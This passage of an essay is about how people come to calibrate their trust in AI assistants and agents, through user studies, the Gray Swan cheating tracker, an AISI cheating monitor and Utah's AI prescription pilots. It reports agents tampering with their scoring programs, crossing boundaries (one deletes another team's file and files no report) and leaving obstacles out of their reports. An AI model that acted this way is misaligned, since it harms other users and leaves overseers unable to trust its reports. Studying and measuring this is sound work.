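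This does not prove that readers of the difficult prose missed what the translation had lost, because they gave only one rating, for overall quality. Some may have noticed the losses but still preferred a version they could follow. A question about missing content would have separated these possibilities. The difficult texts also differed from the simple ones in style and subject.

Mao and colleagues asked about six topics and found that people who trusted the translation tool more were also more willing to give it personal information on all of them. Accurate translation is not evidence that a company safely stores what people type. However, the link was a correlation, and more faithful translation did not reliably make people more willing to share information.

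An assistant's explanations can also lead users to overestimate its reliability. In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A user who judges by the explanation would therefore come to trust a wordier assistant more, even if it were no more accurate.

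Users see even less of the work when the assistant is an agent, which carries out a many-step task and then reports back. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. However, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. An agent could therefore behave better but give a less accurate account of what it did. A user who learns about an agent mainly from its reports will think a task went smoothly if the agent leaves out the obstacles.

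### Moving from one assistant to another

Zajonc reported that the good feeling from repeated exposure spreads to similar things. If so, someone who has grown fond of one assistant will feel comfortable with the next, even though its reliability may be very different.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent's work and crossing a boundary the agent was supposed to respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The user would have seen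 that there was more space.

The table combines scores from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
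| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. A person who found over months of use that GPT-6.2 Astra did what she asked would be badly wrong to expect the same of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The maker's name is not a safe guide either, because the three Gemini models' rates range from 8 to 63 per cent, and someone who knows "Gemini" well may have used only one of them.

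These percentages don't predict how often an agent will cheat in someone's daily work, which may present fewer or different opportunities than Gray Swan's scenarios. An average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model with a score of 8 per cent might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a user whose work resembled the 23 could use the model for years without a problem, then have it cheat every time on a new kind of task.

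An agent that never cheats may still be unreliable because it fails at the task, and the tracker's cheating score would not reflect those failures. But cheating is particularly hard to learn about from practice, because the result can look like success.

Specialists also have trouble detecting cheating by AI agents. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to search the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. They refined this monitor several times and checked it against examples that people had identified by hand, but they still treat their counts as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cases. A user who reads only the final result has far less information.

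### Where practice does teach reliability

People learn more when they can check the advice quickly. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search for housing on a website in three sessions over a week. In each search, only one of twelve homes met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent and a supermarket nearby. Participants could look through the homes themselves or ask the system for a suggestion, then open the suggested home to check it. They earned a bonus of 25 pence for each correct choice.

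Each session contained two searches, and the system's suggestions were either both right (a good session) or both wrong (a bad session). The researchers gave each of the eight possible sequences of good and bad sessions to a different group. For four of these groups, the table shows how many of the people who looked at a suggestion submitted it in the second search of each session.

| Suggestions in the three sessions | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
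|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 63% | 65% | 89% |
| Right, right, wrong | 67% | 71% | 11% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 20% | 20% | 14% |

Each percentage comes from only 7 to 21 people, but the pattern is clear. Two good sessions did not lead people to accept bad suggestions in the third, and most people still accepted good suggestions after two bad sessions. Across all eight groups, people submitted 62 per cent of the correct suggestions they looked at and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. Most of them must have been checking the suggestions, so they were not relying on the system and didn't need to know its error rate to use it well.

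Their stated trust also followed the system's accuracy. It fell when a bad session came after a good one, and in the group that had one bad session and then two good ones, it rose after each good session.

This experiment also tested whether familiarity alone raises trust. In each of the three sessions, half of the eight sequences had good suggestions, so the system was equally accurate, on average, in every session. If familiarity alone raised trust, average trust across all the groups should have risen from session to session, but it did not change significantly (p = 0.881). In the group with only bad suggestions, trust fell slightly. An earlier study of an intelligent system likewise found that trust fell over time among people who got no explanations, while among people who got them, it rose and then returned to its original level.

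These results are evidence against a large mere-exposure effect on trust in assistants, but not against a small one. There were only three sessions, and the questionnaire measured trust, whereas mere exposure mainly affects liking. Tolmeijer and colleagues also excluded the trust scores of 26 people who never used the system, because they had no experience of it to report.

Averaged over the three sessions, trust was higher in the group that got good suggestions only in the first session than in the group that got them only in the last. The researchers concluded that first impressions are especially important. But we would expect the same difference if people simply based their trust on the share of sessions that had been good so far. After the first session, that share was one out of one for the early group, and after the second, one out of two. The late group had seen no good sessions at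 either point. The groups' records were equal only after the third session.

Feedback on an AI's answers is often delayed. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* followed 53 people who received an AI's recommendations in a visual search task over several weeks. It tried to predict their trust from ten variables, focusing on different kinds of delayed feedback. Such a model can be useful even if it doesn't establish what caused trust to change. Many users of AI assistants never find out whether an answer was right, which is a harder problem than delay.

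Programmers are in a better position to learn how reliable an assistant is, which may be why so many say they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it. When an assistant writes code that does not run, the programmer finds out within seconds. After a few weeks she may have a good idea of how often this happens and for which kinds of task. She can also learn when it is quicker to write the code herself.

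Someone practicing with an AI coding assistant learns much less about code that runs but does the wrong thing than about code that crashes. Suppose she asks for a program to add up a year's invoices. The first version crashes, so she learns that the assistant made a mistake. The second prints a plausible total but skips every invoice without a date. Unless she adds up some of the invoices herself, she will count the second version as a success.

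## How exposure can be designed to inform

A programmer who adds up some of the invoices by hand learns something about her assistant that she would not have learned from ordinary use. Designers of demonstrations and trial sessions could build in such checks. To find out whether people learn from a session how reliable a system is, the designers would need to run an experiment that varies exposure and reliability separately, and to score what people learned.

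### An experiment with four groups

Suppose researchers have two versions of a system that look the same, but one is much more reliable. They randomly assign people to four groups. One group has a session with the more reliable version, and another has a session with the less reliable one. The other two groups have no session and instead read a short description of one version that gives no hint of how well it performs. Everyone then rates their trust from 1 to 7, only once, so that having seen the questions before can't affect their answers.

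The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| No session | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Session | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The session with the strong system raised trust by 1.3 points. But the session with the weak system raised it by 0.5, so 0.5 of the 1.3 points did not depend on the strong system being better. The other 0.8 points did:

(5.3 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 4.0) = 0.8.

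Researchers who tested only the strong system would have seen the whole 1.3 points and could not have divided it up.

The 0.5 points may not all come from mere exposure. The weak system may work most of the time, and people who had expected worse would have learned that from the session. A fifth group that saw the system's name and picture as often as the others, but never watched it work, could help separate the two effects. If their average were 4.2, mere exposure would explain about 0.2 of the 0.5 points.

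The weak system also has to fail often enough for people to notice. If it fails at one task in a hundred and a session contains ten tasks, 90 per cent of people will see no failure, and equal ratings for the two systems would mean little. The groups have to be fairly large as well. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the researchers need about 70 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8, or 280 people across four groups. The Graz researchers analysed answers from 48.

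In a useful variation, the researchers would tell the two groups without a session how often each version succeeds. If those groups then differed by more than 0.8 points, a single sentence stating the success rate would have made people's trust more sensitive to reliability than the session did.

### Scoring predictions

This experiment can show that trust responds to reliability, but not how much trust is warranted, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a particular failure rate. Averages of 6.0 for the weak system and 6.8 for the strong one would also differ by 0.8, even if the weak system failed half the time and didn't warrant that much trust.

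A prediction can be right or wrong, so it provides the missing benchmark. After the session, the researchers show people the beginning of some new cases and ask for the probability that the system will succeed at each. Then they compare the answers with what the system did. A common way to do this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

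Here p is the probability the person gave, and o is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Suppose the system succeeds at seven of ten new cases, and three people have made predictions.

| Predictions | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 | 0.21 |
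| 90% for the seven successes, 30% for the three failures | (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.09) / 10 | 0.034 |

The person who always said 90 per cent trusted the system too much, and did no better than if she had always said 50 per cent. The one who always said 70 per cent was right on average but could not tell which cases would go wrong. Only the last person had learned where the system fails, and a questionnaire about general trust could easily have missed that.

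The score also rewards honest answers. If someone believes the chance of success is b and answers p, their expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is lowest when p equals b. Researchers can therefore pay people for low scores without tempting them to exaggerate. The payment also gives participants something to lose, which Jacovi and colleagues consider necessary for measuring trust at all.

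The passengers in Twente came close to making such predictions, but each scene stopped before the outcome, so there was nothing to score them against.

Prediction scores are little help with very rare failures. If a system succeeds at all hundred test cases, a person who always predicted a 99 per cent chance of success scores 0.0001, and a person who always predicted 99.99 per cent scores practically zero. The first person expects a hundred times as many failures as the second, but their scores barely differ.

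### Choosing the cases

The simplest way to avoid a flattering selection of cases is to draw them at random from a record of the system's real use. People then see roughly the mix of successes and failures that users get.

But a small random sample will mostly contain easy cases. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a paper by university researchers and engineers at BMW, argues that we should measure a driver's experience by the number of different situations she has seen the system handle, not by hours or miles. A driver who has watched her car follow a hundred gentle motorway bends is still inexperienced by this standard. According to the paper, there is no agreement on what counts as a separate situation for a driver, so anyone who uses the measure has to choose a definition.

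A presenter could instead show equal numbers of easy and hard cases and explain how often each kind comes up. Without that explanation, someone who saw a system succeed at 99 per cent of easy cases and 80 per cent of hard ones would put its overall success rate at about 90 per cent. If only one real case in ten is hard, the true figure is 97 per cent.

A session should also include failures, because people seem to forget the ones they have only read about. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a 2015 road study in which Matthias Beggiato and colleagues had 15 drivers use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for the first time. The drivers read about the system in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They forgot the system's limits that they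 had read about but never encountered on the road.

Some of the failures should come without warning, since practice with announced limits doesn't teach people to spot unannounced ones. The timing of the failures may matter too, if the Munich reviewers are right that trust depends on the order of people's experiences.

### What to tell people beforehand

Beggiato and Josef Krems had already tested the effect of prior information in a simulator study published in 2013. Fifty-one people drove with the same cruise control three times over six weeks. Some had read a correct description of it, some a description that left out its problems, and some a description that added problems it did not have. Trust and acceptance grew from drive to drive among people who had read the correct description, even though they ran into the problems, but declined among those whose description had left the problems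 out.

A company that hides its product's faults to win trust may therefore lose that trust within weeks, at least if the faults are common enough for customers to encounter them. If the faults are rare, most customers will never find out, so the company still has an incentive to hide them.

The information has to be about performance, such as how often a parking assistant hits the kerb. The labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" don't provide that. In Dorsch and Deroy (2024), *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, 478 people read about guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged three kinds of driving assistance. Those who read "trustworthy" thought the AI would be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill, but they did not think it more capable, and their overall acceptance was no higher. Even the two differences may be due to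 chance, because the researchers tested 13 outcomes. If these were independent, two or more would reach significance by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

### Displaying reliability during use

A system can also display its confidence while people use it. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers ride in a simulated automated car in snow, and gave some of them a continuous display of the car's estimated ability to cope. The drivers with the display took over faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which the researchers saw as better calibration. Lower trust is not better in itself, but taking over faster while watching the road less suggests that the display helped drivers recognize when to pay attention.

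Alexander Kunze and colleagues got a similar result in 2019 with a display shaped like a heartbeat. Drivers watched the road more when the car's uncertainty was higher, and they took over more safely. But the display also increased their workload and interfered with the other activities that automated cars are mostly meant to let them do.

A 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found the same benefit with an AI adviser, and a further limit. People predicted strangers' incomes with the AI's help. When the AI displayed its confidence, people followed it more in cases where its confidence was high. Their final decisions did not become more accurate, probably because they had no information about the strangers that the AI lacked. Knowing that an adviser is unsure is useful only to people who can do better themselves or ask someone else.

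In their experiments with language models, Steyvers and colleagues also rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's own confidence, and people then judged the accuracy of the answers better. This works only to the extent that the model is less confident when it is wrong. A display that showed high confidence during a failure would be worse than no display, so researchers should test displays on cases where the system is confident and wrong.

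### Measuring what people check

*Trust in automated vehicles* recommends combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour, such as eye tracking. The paper cites a 2016 study by Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues in which drivers' reported trust was closely related to how often they looked up to monitor the car. Reported trust and behaviour don't always match, as when drivers went back to their videos before their trust had recovered from a swerve.

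Researchers could record whether people open the sources an AI assistant cites or run the code it writes. The total amount of checking is hard to interpret, because a person who checks less may have become careless or may have learned that the assistant is good. Comparing checking across tasks is more informative. Suppose an assistant is wrong about 1 per cent of spellings and 20 per cent of references. A user who begins by checking half of everything, and later checks 5 per cent of spellings and 90 per cent of references, has learned that its references are less reliable. If she ends up checking a quarter of each, she has probably just become less careful.

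People in these sessions need something else to do, or they have no reason to stop watching. But *Trust in automated vehicles* points out that other tasks keep drivers from seeing how the car behaves. A session could deal with this by having people watch first and offering them the other task only afterwards.

### The costs of showing failures

The strongest practical objection to showing failures is that people may then reject a system that would have helped them. Many of the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did this. If an automated car has half as many accidents as its owner, and an accurate film of its worst moments persuades her to keep driving herself, the film has made her less safe.

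Part of the remedy is to show how the alternative performs on the same cases. Someone who watches a model's forecasts go wrong should also see how often her own would have been wrong. Presenters who include a failure on purpose also have to give the real failure rate. One failure in a session of ten rides looks like a rate of 10 per cent, which is a hundred times too high if the real rate is one in a thousand. The passenger has to rely on someone else for the real figure.

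*Trust in automated vehicles* suggests that excessive trust matters less in driverless taxis, because the passenger never has to take over, and that the main risk is that people won't use them. This is right about the ride itself, but the passenger still decides whether to get in, and she needs to know how safe the car is to decide well.

A short session doesn't give people enough time to learn about rare failures firsthand, whichever cases it includes. According to the same paper, simulator studies of trust in automated vehicles average about two hours per participant. People have to rely on someone else's tests to learn about a failure that happens once in ten thousand hours.

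### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

One such test began in Utah on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health, a start-up, has permission from the state to let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician checks a 10 per cent sample each month and every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot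 Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), however, describes the last check as weekly, and in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, refers to the "next" 500 or so patients, which would make about 600 in all.

Suppose the physicians find no errors at all. By the rule of three, the results would leave open the following error rates:

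| Cases without an error | Highest error rate left open (95% bound) | Chance of this result if the AI errs once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

A hundred cases without an error would rule out an error rate of one prescription in twenty, which is worth knowing before the AI prescribes alone. Five hundred would still leave open an error rate of one in 170. They could not rule out a serious reaction that affects one patient in a thousand, since an AI that caused such reactions would more often than not get through 500 patients without one. That uncertainty may be acceptable for mild acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that can kill.

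The AI can disagree with physicians in some cases and still advance. According to ABC News, the targets include 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve each step in writing. If the agreement target applies to the first 100 cases, an AI that physicians would agree with 96 per cent of the time in the long run has a 79 per cent chance of meeting it, while one with a long-run rate of 90 per cent has a 6 per cent chance. The better AI is about 14 times as likely to meet the target, so news that the AI has met it is evidence that it is the better of the two. This news gives a patient a better reason to trust the AI than one pleasant session with the app could, and her trust would be warranted because a worse AI would probably have failed.

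This depends on physicians being a good standard. They review a prescription the AI has already written and may approve a reasonable choice they would not have made themselves. The test would be harder if they sometimes wrote their own prescription before seeing the AI's. The company could also add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage, stopping them before they reached patients, to measure how many the physicians catch.

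In late November 2026, seven weeks into the pilot, Utah's AI office published a draft law on medical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. In the pilot, only the first 100 acne patients get such a review. Reviews done after the output reaches the patient can measure the error rate but can't prevent a particular error.

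The last stage is the weakest measurement. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random 10 per cent sample would have a 59 per cent chance of missing all five. The review of every side effect should catch some of these errors, but not those where a patient gets a cream that doesn't work and gives up.

Nolla also has evidence from before the pilot. It reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, and Fadul told KSL that the company had tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases. An agreement rate measured on that many cases would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, so its value as evidence depends on who chose the cases, who judged them and whether the patients in them resemble those who will use the app.

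An earlier Utah pilot shows why this is worth asking. When the state let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's figure that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. The two figures measure different things, so the AI did not necessarily get worse, but a patient who expected the first figure to hold for renewals would have been too confident. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the pilot's stages, which are longer than Nolla's, as 250 patients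 with review in real time and 1,000 with review afterwards. A clean record on the 1,000 would lower the bound to 0.3 per cent.

The new pilots also have outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides for Nolla to share data with auditors the office has vetted, and forbids the company to imply in its advertising that the state endorses the product. The advertising rule is sensible because Utah allowed the pilot before the AI had treated anyone under it. Patients who trusted the AI in its first week on the basis of that permission would have been relying on the state's judgement of a plan rather than on results.

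Fadul hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in using AI for urinary tract infections and influenza. Five hundred good prescriptions for adults with mild acne would be some evidence that the service can prescribe well for teenagers with mild acne, but almost no evidence that it can do so for infections.
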